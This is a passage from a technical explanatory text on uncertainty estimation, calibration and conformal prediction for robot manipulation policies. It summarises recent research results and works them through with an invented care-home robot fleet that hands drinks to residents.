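The split is unreliable when the networks make the same mistake, which can happen when they learn from the same logs. Keller and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions. If both networks misclassified the tremor as a firm grip and gave 95%, the epistemic part would be zero. Ensembles also take more computation, because the operator has to train and run every member, although only one of them moves the robot.

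### Disagreement between flow policies

Many recent VLAs do not output a probability for each action. A *flow policy* starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several small steps, often ten, until they form a short sequence of movement commands. At each step the network computes a velocity, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment. A diffusion policy similarly removes noise step by step.

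The easiest way to get an uncertainty score from such a policy is to give it the same image several times with different random starts and measure how much the resulting movements differ. Each repeat requires one extra sample, though a graphics processor can compute many at once. The spread mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, since the network stays the same. It is large when the policy has a harmless choice of routes round the vase, and it can be small when the policy has learned one bad movement and repeats it from every random start.

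Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compared the velocities of two policies instead. They fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders, and computed

D ≈ (1/N) Σ [s / (1 − s)] ‖v₁(xₛ, o) − v₂(xₛ, o)‖²

Here o is the observation, including the instruction, xₛ is the partly finished movement at stage s, v₁ and v₂ are the velocities from the two networks, and N is the number of steps. With ten steps, the weight s/(1 − s) rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, so differences between the velocities count most when the movement is nearly complete. The final score averages D over several random starts and both orderings of the two networks. The continuous form of this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions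 are, if the velocities are exact, and approximates it if they come from trained networks.

They tested the score in simulation and on a real Franka FR3 arm, which stacked bowls, put a bowl on a plate and put a Lego brick away in a drawer. To make the scenes unfamiliar, they added objects such as fruit or a pan to the background. They set the alarm threshold using ten successful rollouts per task. On the real arm, the score reached a *balanced accuracy* of 0.73, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the simulated and real tests, the score averaged 0.72, eight points better than the best alternative.

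An ensemble of four policies raised the figure on the real arm to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds to each decision, compared with 89 for an ensemble of two. In the invented fleet, that delay would be a quarter of the duration of each burst of commands. A faster version of the two-policy score added 32 milliseconds and still reached 0.70.

### Varying the weights of one policy

Engineers can avoid training a second policy by changing the first one slightly and checking how much its predictions change. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, they switch off a random selection of the network's units, run it, and repeat this perhaps twenty times. The variance of the predictions is the uncertainty estimate. This needs no extra training, but each estimate takes twenty runs. It also suits only networks trained with dropout, which rules out some pretrained VLAs.

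A *Laplace approximation* starts from the trained weights θ̂ and treats other plausible weights as a bell curve around them:

θ ~ N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

H is the curvature of the training loss at θ̂, plus a term for prior assumptions. The curve is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because the data have fixed the weights closely, and wide where the loss is nearly flat, because many weights fit about equally well. Engineers draw weights from the curve and compare the resulting predictions. For a network with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, so they often apply the method only to the last layer. The estimate then cannot reflect uncertainty in the earlier layers, which process the images. Even the full version covers only weights near one solution, and very different weights might fit the data equally well.

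Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, skipped the curvature and added random changes to selected weight matrices:

ΔW = (σ / √d) A Bᵀ

A and B are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the strength of the change. Narrow matrices save memory because the computer doesn't have to store a random number for every weight. The unchanged policy and four altered copies each compute a movement from the same random start. The robot carries out only the unchanged policy's movement, and the score is the variance between all five.

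In 6,000 simulated rollouts with moved objects, altered scenes, or altered colours and textures, the score separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.866. Sampling from the unchanged policy reached 0.814 and did worse in all twelve groups of tests. This supports the idea that uncertainty about the weights predicts failure better than variation in the movements. In simulation, failure alarms came on average a little over halfway through the rollout.

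The method's weak point is σ. The best value in simulation was 0.6, but on a real arm that put a cup in a box, the best value Lee and Har tried was 0.1. At 0.30, the AUROC on the arm fell to 0.400, worse than guessing. They needed 30 rollouts, including ten failures, to find this out. The method requires no training, but somebody has to record failures on the robot being used.

### Measuring distance from the training data

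A *Gaussian process* is a model whose uncertainty grows explicitly with distance from the data. It uses a similarity function, called a kernel, that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. For a new input z and training inputs Z, the remaining variance is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

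where K holds the similarities between the training inputs and λ allows for noise.

Gaussian processes suit problems with a few numerical inputs, such as predicting how far the arm sags under a load. Suppose the fleet has data for a single 200 g tumbler, ℓ is 100 g and λ is 0.01. The variance is then 0.01 for another 200 g tumbler, 0.64 for a 300 g cup and 0.98 for a 400 g mug, where 1 means the data contribute nothing. A multiple of the standard deviation could serve as the error margin ε in the safety filter if the kernel describes the arm well. If the true sag changes abruptly at some weight, a smooth kernel will understate the error there.

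The computation needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of training examples. A harder problem is that distances between raw images mean little, because moving a lamp can change more pixels than removing the glass. Keller and colleagues therefore applied the formula to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a policy computes from its inputs before choosing an action. Their faster version took about a fiftieth as long to compute as the two-policy velocity score.

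They tested it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in the LIBERO simulator, using policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations of each task. Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the velocity score. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the tasks by uncertainty exactly matched ranking them by failure rate. Ranking the tasks by how few demonstrations each had gave a higher correlation, 0.82, and both uncertainty scores largely reflected which tasks the policy had been trained on most.

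That is still useful when nobody has a count, as with a new object or room, but much less useful for choosing among handovers of the same kind. After ten rounds of further training, the better of the two scores separated failures from successes within a task with an AUROC of only 0.61, and the other, the velocity score, reached 0.55. Part of the reason is that about 44% of the variation in outcomes arose between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, which no score computed before the robot moves could have predicted.

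### Confidence from action tokens

Some VLAs choose actions much as a language model chooses words. One of them, OpenVLA, divides each of seven action dimensions, six for motion and one for the gripper, into 256 intervals and assigns a probability to each interval. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, took the highest probability in each dimension and averaged the seven:

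c = (1/7) Σ max p

This takes almost no extra computation, because the policy already computes the probabilities. However, they are probabilities of the next command, not of a successful handover. After the glass has hit the floor, a policy may assign a very high probability to the command to withdraw the arm. In simulation, Zollo and Zemel found that confidence could remain high towards the end of failed rollouts, when success was no longer possible.

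To find out whether such numbers can serve as probabilities of success, engineers group rollouts with similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of successes. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |success rate_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of rollouts in group b and N is the total. Suppose the operator of the invented fleet runs a deliberately difficult test of 1,000 handovers with wet tumblers:

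| Stated confidence | Handovers | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 679 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 95% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **849** | **84.9%** | | **0.124** |

The scores rank the handovers well. A randomly chosen failure has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen success about 87% of the time, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.87. But the probabilities are badly wrong. If the robot followed the rule "hand over at 95% or more", it would go ahead with 900 handovers and drop 71, while the stated confidences imply only 17 drops.

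Conversely, a policy that gave 84.9% for every handover would have an ECE of zero on this test but would be useless for deciding which ones to stop. Researchers therefore also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which improves both when the probabilities are accurate and when they separate successes from failures. The negative log-likelihood penalises confident failures even more heavily.

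The operator could repair the probabilities by replacing 99%, 95% and 90% with 97%, 75% and 20%. On these 1,000 handovers the ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score from 0.131 to 0.074, while the AUROC would stay at 0.87, because the order has not changed. A common repair of this kind, *Platt scaling*, fits a smooth curve:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

The operator fits α and β to recorded outcomes and then has to check the result on other handovers.

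### How well calibrated VLAs are

Zollo and Zemel measured calibration for 22 combinations of policy and task set in LIBERO, with 500 rollouts each. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.2% of rollouts on LIBERO-10, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.381. On an easier task set that varied the object, it succeeded in 88.0%, with an ECE of 0.060. But good policies were not always well calibrated, and another VLA, UniVLA, succeeded in 97.2% of rollouts on one task set with an ECE of 0.162. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, most of that error must have been underconfidence.

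Two simple repairs helped. The first averaged the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still followed the original wording. On one task set, this cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053. However, only 10% to 43% of the rewordings, depending on the task set, produced exactly the same first arm motion as the original, so the average partly describes movements the robot did not make. The second repair fitted a separate Platt curve for each action dimension, which in some cases lowered the error by almost 20%.

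These errors are still large for the handover claim. The smallest ECE that Zollo and Zemel reported after averaging over rewordings was 0.036, in simulation. The invented operator claims fewer than one drop in 100 handovers, so a calibration error of that size would be more than three times the maximum drop rate. The policy's confidence estimate may help the robot decide when to pause, but it can't replace a count of real drops.

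### Short spikes and long averages

Confidence also changes during a rollout. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then levelled off or worsened. Averaging confidence over all the steps so far separated successes from failures better, but made the probabilities less accurate. Near the end, almost all the rollouts with the lowest average confidence failed, even though that confidence was still high.

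Averaging uncertainty over a whole task can also hide a brief spike at a critical moment. Suppose a policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible actions, is 0.5 throughout a 30-second handover except for one second at 3.0, when the gripper opens. The average is 0.58. In another handover, the arm moves a little hesitantly but nothing goes wrong, and the entropy is 0.8 throughout. Ranking by average makes this safe handover the more uncertain of the two. Ranking by the highest one-second average puts them in the right order, with 3.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

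Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, found the same problem in simulated rollouts of OpenVLA. On LIBERO-10, average entropy separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Using the highest average within a moving window raised the AUROC to 0.699. They then added weights for moments when the commands reversed direction and for each of the seven action dimensions. With the weights and window tuned on rollouts with known outcomes, the AUROC reached 0.838. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four task sets, which makes sense because many failures happen as it opens or closes.

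Taking the highest single value did not work because successful rollouts contain brief, harmless spikes. On LIBERO-10, windows of about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds worked best. Averaging did much less harm on a set of pick-and-place tasks, where the plain average reached 0.845. It is mainly a problem for long tasks with several stages, such as fetching a glass from another room and then handing it over.

A better ranking did not always produce better decisions. On one task set, the AUROC rose from 0.542 to 0.793, but the share of correct decisions at the chosen threshold fell from 74.4% to 69.2%. The scores also covered whole rollouts, including what happened after the mistake, so they do not show that an alarm would have come before any damage occurred.

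### Reading the policy's activations

A *probe* is a small network trained to predict failure from a policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025), an influential example, uses features that several tasks share, so a detector trained on some tasks can work on others. Its training treats every step of a failed rollout as an example of failure.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) questioned that way of labelling in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. If a robot drops a glass after ten seconds and then gropes about for another twenty, a probe trained on the whole rollout may learn to recognise the groping rather than the signs of a coming drop. They instead marked when each failure began and used only the steps before it.

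Their probe works as follows:

1. At each step, it averages the activations for each of two cameras and for the instruction, and joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers.
2. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, updates a summary of the rollout so far.
3. One small network turns the summary into a failure score, and another estimates the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress.
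4. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop or call for help.

The probe adds less than one millisecond per step. Podolinsky and colleagues collected 3,180 labelled episodes from two simulators and eight tasks on real robots. On unfamiliar tasks, the probe scored up to 30% better on their measure of early detection than the best competing learned detector. They also used calibration data to set thresholds that limit both false alarms and missed failures, a method closely related to conformal prediction.

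Training a probe requires labelled failures, so somebody has to watch each failed rollout and mark when it began to go wrong. If a robot drops a glass during a handover, that is when the gripper starts to open, not when the glass lands. A probe may also miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training, which are the ones a care home would most want to hear about.

### Confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs

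The main objection to all these estimators is that a network can be confident but wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The policy may not distinguish the new resident's closed hand from a firm grip. If so, its token probabilities will be high, repeated samples will agree, and the hand's embedding will lie close to those of familiar residents. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can merge inputs that should stay separate, and their method does not prevent this.

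Good evidence supports the objection. OpenVLA's stated confidence was far too high on LIBERO-10 even though its developers had fine-tuned it for those tasks, so a policy can be overconfident on familiar tasks too. In one of Lee and Har's simulated tests, with objects in new positions, the policy succeeded only 21% of the time. Its sampled movements were about as consistent when it failed as when it succeeded, so their spread separated failures from successes with an AUROC of only 0.484. Changing the weights raised the AUROC only to 0.640.

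But the same studies show that the objection is weaker against some scores than others. Lee and Har describe a policy that picked up a bowl and put it down where the plate had stood during training, although the plate had moved. Their perturbation score crossed the alarm threshold before the failure. In Keller and colleagues' tests, all three whole-policy scores reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on strong rewordings, translations into German and a blacked-out wrist camera. Scores that measure disagreement between networks or distance from the training data often reveal unfamiliar inputs, and they deserve more trust here than the policy's own stated confidence.

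They also react to harmless novelty. Mild image noise raised the unfamiliarity score for the wrist camera without any observed loss of success. The more sensitive of Keller and colleagues' two scores detected almost perfectly some changes that lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others that caused complete failure. Römer and colleagues' velocity score raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar observations. If the same rate applied to the invented fleet's 2,000 handovers a day, the robots would still raise about 380 false alarms a day, compared with about six drops at a rate of three per 1,000 handovers.

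No estimator was best in every test. Lee and Har trained a policy for a real arm with a green cup and tested it with a black one. The test included 30 successful and 20 failed rollouts. A simple novelty detector reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for their own method. Novelty may have been a better guide because the robot had only one task and the cup's colour affected its performance.

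The evidence from real robots is thin. Zollo and Zemel, Tang and colleagues, and Keller and colleagues worked only in simulation. Römer and colleagues, Lee and Har, and Podolinsky and colleagues also used real robots. In the real-robot tests by Römer and colleagues and by Lee and Har, the tasks involved bowls, a Lego brick and cups, and nobody took an object from the gripper. The simulated tasks involved household objects rather than a person who might hesitate, tug or change their mind, so the results provide little information about the uncertainty that comes from the resident. A robot in the invented fleet could sensibly respond to a high uncertainty score by keeping the gripper closed or calling a member of staff, but a low score should not override the safeguard that waits for a steady pull.

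### Using a score after the policy changes

An uncertainty score describes a particular version of the policy, so the weekly release raises the question of whether last week's score still works. The parts that need attention differ from one estimator to another:

| Estimator | What to do after retraining the policy |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | Retrain every member, including those that never move a robot |
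| Dropout or sampling | Check that the spread still predicts failure |
| Laplace approximation | Recompute the curvature at the new weights |
| Weight perturbation | Check the strength σ, and choose it again if necessary |
| Gaussian process on embeddings | Run the demonstrations through the new policy and refit |
| Gaussian process for the arm's motion | Refit if the arm or its loads have changed, or if the new policy moves in unfamiliar ways |
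| Token probabilities | Refit the Platt curves |
| Probe | Test it on the new activations, and retrain it if it does worse |

Any alarm threshold needs checking too, because the scores may have moved up or down together.

Two of the studies followed policies through repeated fine-tuning, but both updated the score along with the policy, so neither tested an unchanged score on a new policy. Römer and colleagues retrained both members of their ensemble in each of 15 rounds. Averaged over the rounds, the rank correlation between the velocity score and failure ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 across three policies. They describe this as calibration, but the correlation shows only that higher scores tended to go with failure, not that any probability was accurate. Keller and colleagues refitted their Gaussian process in every round, which took about one minute on a graphics processor.

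An uncertainty score can become less useful as the policy improves, even if the score is updated. Keller and colleagues used several scores to choose which starting situations to hand over to a stronger policy, a stand-in for human help. They measured the benefit on a scale from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for choosing with perfect hindsight. The four best scores reached 0.63 to 0.65 before fine-tuning, but only 0.20 to 0.39 after ten rounds. At the start, the policy had never seen seven of the ten tasks, and those were easy to pick out. Once it had seen some demonstrations of every task, the remaining difficulty was mostly in predicting which attempts at a familiar task would fail, which is much harder.

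The hypothetical fleet is already at that later stage. Its policy has practised thousands of handovers, and the operator wants to know which of today's 2,000 will go wrong. At three drops per 1,000 handovers, a new version produces about 42 drops in its first week, few of them alike. If the operator needs recorded failures to check a score or retrain a probe, it won't have most of them until the version that produced them is about to be replaced.

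## Turning uncertainty scores into error bounds with conformal prediction

An uncertainty score can rank handovers by risk, but the operator also needs design figures, such as how much room to leave for error when the arm moves near a resident. Conformal prediction can provide these by using a record of past errors to bound the next one. It works with any kind of model, even one whose confidence estimates are badly wrong. The operator can build this record without waiting for drops, as long as the score measures something that happens in every handover.

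Suppose the robots in the invented fleet predict where a resident's hand will be in one second. The score for a handover is the distance between the predicted position and the actual position, which a camera in the dining room measures just before the gripper opens.

### Ranking the next handover

In *split conformal prediction*, the usual version, engineers train the predictor on one part of the data and compute scores on the rest, called the calibration data. They keep the parts separate because a network's errors on its training examples tend to be smaller than its errors on new data.

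The operator picks 99 calibration handovers at random and sorts their scores from smallest to largest. If the next handover's score is exchangeable with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 90th smallest old score only if it lands in one of the top ten places, which has a 10% chance. So if the 90th smallest score is 6 cm, the next prediction has at least a 90% chance of being off by 6 cm or less.

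The same argument works for any number n of calibration scores and any permitted error rate a. The operator calculates

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and uses the kth smallest score as the bound C. The new score exceeds C only if it ranks above k among all n + 1 scores, so

P(new score > C) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ a

Ties between scores can only lower this probability. The proof does not depend on how good the predictor is or how its errors are distributed, though a poor predictor gets a large bound.

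The "+ 1" counts the new handover, and it matters in small samples. With ten calibration scores, the ninth smallest covers 90% of those scores, but the next score stays within it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time.

The bound is also not much looser than necessary. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that if the scores vary continuously, *coverage* (the probability that the bound holds) exceeds 1 − a by at most 1/(n + 1). They tested the method on a simulated robot with noisy sensors, repeating the test 500 times for each calibration set size. The target was 95%, and the bound held in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance would produce differences of this size.

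### How many handovers a bound needs

If k is larger than n, even the largest calibration score is too small to serve as the bound, so the method can't give a finite one. A finite bound requires at least (1 − a)/a calibration cases.

| Permitted error rate | Bound from 99 handovers | Fewest handovers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90th smallest score | 9 |
| 1% | Largest score | 99 |
| 0.1% | None | 999 |
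| 1 in a million | None | 999,999 |

The invented fleet would take about 71 weeks to make the last number of handovers, so conformal prediction, like counting, cannot replace the fixed safeguards against rare, severe harms.

With only the minimum number of calibration handovers, the bound at a 1% error rate is the largest prediction error among them, so a single unusual handover determines it. If a loose sleeve caused a 40 cm error in that handover, the bound is 40 cm for everyone.

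Coverage also depends on which handovers the operator picked for calibration. Another 99 might give a bound of 5 cm or 7 cm, and the share of future errors within it would differ too. For continuous scores, this share follows a beta distribution. With 99 handovers and a permitted error rate of 10%, its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.03. The operator calculates the bound once and uses it for thousands of handovers, so the actual coverage stays at the level set by that one sample, usually between about 84% and 95%. With 999 calibration handovers, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

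The operator can also use a more cautious rank, such as the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. This widens the bound, but coverage will then be at least 90% for about 97% of possible calibration sets.

### Who the average leaves out

The 90% is also an average over residents, which engineers call *marginal coverage*. Suppose 200 of the fleet's 2,000 daily handovers go to wheelchair users, whose armrests often hide their hands from the robot's cameras. The bound might hold in 95% of the other handovers (1,710 of 1,800) but only 45% of those to wheelchair users (90 of 200). Overall, it would hold in 1,800 of the 2,000 handovers, which still meets the 90% guarantee.

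Lindemann and colleagues point out in their survey that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. One such assumption is that only a limited number of different inputs can occur. In practice, the operator can divide residents into a few groups and calibrate each separately. The fleet collects 99 handovers with wheelchair users in half a day. The resident with a tremor is harder to cover. If she takes ten drinks a day, the fleet collects only 70 handovers with her in the week before the next version of the policy arrives, which is enough for a 10% bound but not for a 1% bound.

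Another approach divides each error by the error size the model predicts, and calibrates the ratio. If the calibrated ratio is 3, a resident with a predicted error of 2 cm gets a bound of 6 cm, and one with a predicted error of 6 cm gets 18 cm. This is a good use for a learned policy's uncertainty scores. The approach usually distributes the errors more fairly, but its guarantee still holds only on average.

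How the operator samples handovers also matters. One person's handovers resemble each other, so 99 handovers with the same three residents contain much less information than one handover with each of 99 residents. Handovers with only those three would not be exchangeable with a handover to somebody new.

### Planning a path around a moving person

To plan more than a second ahead, a robot needs a bound at each future moment. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, turn such bounds into clearances as follows:

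1. A network predicts where a person will be at each of T future time steps.
2. Engineers compare its predictions with recorded human trajectories and calculate a conformal bound C for each step.
3. The planner looks for a path that keeps the robot at least d + C from the predicted position at every step, where d is the distance it must keep from the person.

If the person is within C of the predicted position and the robot is at least d + C away from that position, the robot is at least d away from the person. For example, if the gripper must stay 0.30 m from a resident's face and the bound C for half a second ahead is 0.08 m, the planner has to keep the gripper at least 0.38 m from the face's predicted position.

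The bounds must all hold for the whole path to be safe. Lindemann and colleagues use the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Keeping the total to 5% over 20 steps means limiting each step's failure probability to 0.25%. That requires at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration trajectories. With exactly 399, the bound at each step is the largest error the engineers recorded for that step.

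Bounds also grow as the robot predicts further ahead. If the bound two seconds ahead were 0.35 m, the planner would have to leave 0.65 m of clearance, and the robot might find no permitted path to the table. Lindemann and colleagues therefore recommend replanning at every step with new observations, and derive bounds for predictions one step ahead, which are usually much tighter. They illustrate the method with a simulated self-driving car at a crossing full of pedestrians.

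Their proof assumes that the robot's movements do not change how people move. That may be roughly true when a cautious car passes pedestrians, but it is false when a robot holds out a glass and a resident reaches for it in response.

The union bound often requires more data than necessary, because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. An alternative is to divide each error by the typical error at that step, then score each trajectory by its largest result over the 20 steps. A 5% bound on this score needs only 19 trajectories, but with so few, a single large error in one trajectory would set the margins for the whole path.

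### Wider margins only where they help

A fixed margin can be too wide in an empty corridor and too narrow at a doorway. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that uses 20 features, including passage width and obstacle density, to choose the margin at each point of a path. They then used separate calibration data to adjust the margins.

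In simulated offices, a shopping mall and other spaces, with faults such as a laser sensor that missed some glass, the robot succeeded in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% when it used a standard conformal margin. Compared with a planner that had no conformal margin, the robot's paths were 4.5% longer, or 12.2% longer with the standard margin.

The robot also spent 2.9% of its path within 0.20 m of an obstacle, compared with 1.8% for the standard margin. Its radius was 0.17 m, so this probably left a gap of 3 cm or less. A resident might be uncomfortable with a robot passing that close, even though the same gap is acceptable beside a wall.

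The calibration formula uses individual points on a path, so any coverage guarantee holds on average across points rather than for a complete journey. A 91.5% success rate is also far below what a care home would accept for avoiding collisions.

### Asking for help when more than one action remains

Conformal prediction can also produce a list of possible actions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that plan with a large language model (LLM). Their system, KnowNo, chooses each action in four steps:

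1. The LLM writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The LLM answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it assigns to the letters A to E serve as its confidence in the five options.
3. The system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − C. The calibration score is 1 minus the confidence in the correct option, and C is the conformal bound on it.
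4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The options that remain form the *prediction set*. Suppose a resident asks for "my glass" and C is 0.80. The set then contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.20. If the LLM gives 0.55 to the water and 0.35 to the juice, the robot asks her which she means. If it gives 0.90 to the water, the robot brings the water.

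The set contains the correct option at the chosen rate, so if the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses correctly at least that often. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and set the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One was an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's taste. The other was a mobile robot in an office kitchen that received ambiguous requests, such as one to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold, which they tuned to match KnowNo's rate of planning errors in simulation.

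| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

In the sorting test, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the 50 trials with KnowNo and in all 50 trials with the simpler rule.

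The kitchen robot planned correctly in 87% of trials, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so it doesn't cover failures such as choosing the right glass and then dropping it.

The help rates are a problem too. At the kitchen rate, the care-home fleet would ask about 1,340 questions a day. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers made the requests ambiguous on purpose. The guarantee also assumes that residents answer correctly, but a resident with dementia may not know the answer or may say yes to everything.

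A worse model also leads to more requests for help rather than more mistakes. When Ren and colleagues replaced their LLM with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. They did not run that comparison on the robot.

### Calibrating a whole task

Fetching a drink takes many decisions, and each one affects what the robot encounters next, so steps from the same task are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore gives each calibration task a single score, based on the step where the LLM assigned the lowest confidence to the correct action. A bound that holds for this step also holds for every other step in the task.

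Calibrating on single steps instead can leave coverage below the target, as Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) found in *ENCP*. They tested simulated agents that followed spoken-style directions through scanned buildings. With a target of 90%, step-by-step calibration of a navigation model called DUET put the correct action in the prediction set at only 85.4% of steps. Their method scores each route by its worst step and adjusts the scores for the model's confidence. It covered 96.5% of steps, but the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7.

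Calibration and testing used different buildings, which may explain some of the shortfall. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes from the same pool, their method's average coverage of complete routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

They also simulated requests for help, which were answered by a program that knew the whole map and never made a mistake. DUET completed 71.2% of the routes without help. When it asked for help only if its set held more than 15 actions, it asked at 6.4% of steps and completed 76.9% of routes. Lowering the limit to eight actions raised these figures to 32.3% and 91.1%. When it asked about every set with more than one action, it asked at 68.7% of steps and completed 98.8% of routes.

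A higher limit makes the robot less of a nuisance, but coverage then no longer ensures correct action. If the robot acts while eight options remain, it may choose a wrong one even with a guarantee that the right one is among them.

Another way to reduce questions is to train the model to produce smaller sets. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small LLM with a penalty for sets that contain a wrong action alongside the correct one. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95%, the penalty reduced the help rate from 12.7% of steps to 9.7% and raised the share of missions completed without a request for help from 41.2% to 49.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the help rate down from 100%, so most of the improvement came from a better model. The penalty's benefit also shrank as the target rose, and at 96% the help rate fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

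### Learning from the moments when somebody says stop

Engineers cannot always write down what counts as unsafe. A nurse might object to a robot's arm moving behind a resident's head, even if it keeps the required distance. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and is asked to stop each one when the robot's behaviour becomes unsafe. The robot's state at each stop becomes an example of an unsafe state.

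During operation, the system measures the distance from the robot's current state to the nearest example and raises an alarm if that distance falls below a threshold. Because there may be only about 25 examples, Feldman and colleagues set none aside for calibration. Instead, they use *full conformal prediction*, which treats each example in turn as the new case and measures its distance to the others. They prove that, for this kind of score, engineers can calculate one threshold in advance.

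The alarm then misses at most a chosen share of future unsafe rollouts, averaged over possible sets of examples. With 25 examples, the smallest share that gives a usable threshold is 1 in 26, or about 4%. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so an alarm that sounded constantly would satisfy it. With a poor distance measure, the alarm flags nearly everything as unsafe.

An alarm also counts as a success if it sounds at the moment the rollout becomes unsafe, which is too late for a falling glass. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the person stop the rollout early, or that engineers mark a state several time steps before the failure. They used the method to warn when a camera-guided quadcopter would miss a gate, and to make another quadcopter's controller more cautious in tests with 30 flights. A nurse's judgement of a handover is probably harder to represent as a distance between states.

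### From a bounded score to an unhurt resident

The care home wants nobody to get hurt, but conformal prediction does not guarantee that. The decision to open the gripper shows how much more argument is needed to get from an error bound to that goal.

Suppose a learned model estimates several times a second how likely the resident is to be holding the tumbler. To calibrate it, staff stage 99 handovers in which they touch the tumbler without taking it, and the operator records the highest estimate from each. The gripper may open only if the estimate exceeds the largest of these 99 values. If the next handover in which someone touches the tumbler without taking it is exchangeable with the staged ones, the probability that the gripper opens is at most 1%. The operator records the highest estimate because the model checks repeatedly and so has many chances to be wrong in a single handover.

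To turn this into a drop rate, the operator has to know how often loose touches happen. If they occur in 400 of the 2,000 daily handovers, the operator should expect at most four early openings a day, or 0.2% of handovers, well below the claimed limit of 1 in 100. About one calibration set in twenty would give a threshold that lets through more than 3% of loose touches, or more than 12 early openings a day. Even 12 would be only 0.6% of handovers. However, the limit also has to cover tumblers that slip from a wet hand after a firm hold, a risk the score does not measure. Staff with steady hands may also touch a tumbler quite differently from the residents.

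Injuries require a further step. Let a *breach* be any case in which the score exceeds its bound. Then

P(injury) = P(breach) × P(injury | breach) + P(no breach) × P(injury | no breach)

where the vertical line means "given". Conformal prediction limits only P(breach). The safeguards have to make an injury unlikely when a breach does occur. The last term includes every harm that the score does not measure, such as the arm hitting a neighbour's elbow while it correctly predicts the resident's hand.

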